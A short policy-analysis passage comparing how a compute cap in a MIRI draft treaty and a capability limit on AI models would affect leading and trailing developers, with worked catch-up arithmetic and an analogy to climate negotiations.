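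A numeric limit can also favour those who moved fastest before governments agreed on it. MIRI's draft treaty would let companies keep using models such as Grok 4, which was trained with about 500 times the compute allowed for a new model. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a newcomer would have to wait about 5.7 years to match Grok 4, and longer if the treaty also banned research on better algorithms. Climate negotiators face the same problem when a country claims a share of the carbon budget in proportion to its current emissions.

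A capability limit would do more to help developers that are behind. If the leader has to stop at 180 points and a rival at 170 gains 14 points a year, the rival catches up in under nine months. Without the limit, they would stay ten points apart if both advanced at the same pace. The leading companies therefore have a reason to prefer no limit, or a compute cap that protects their existing models, while their rivals have a reason to prefer a capability limit.
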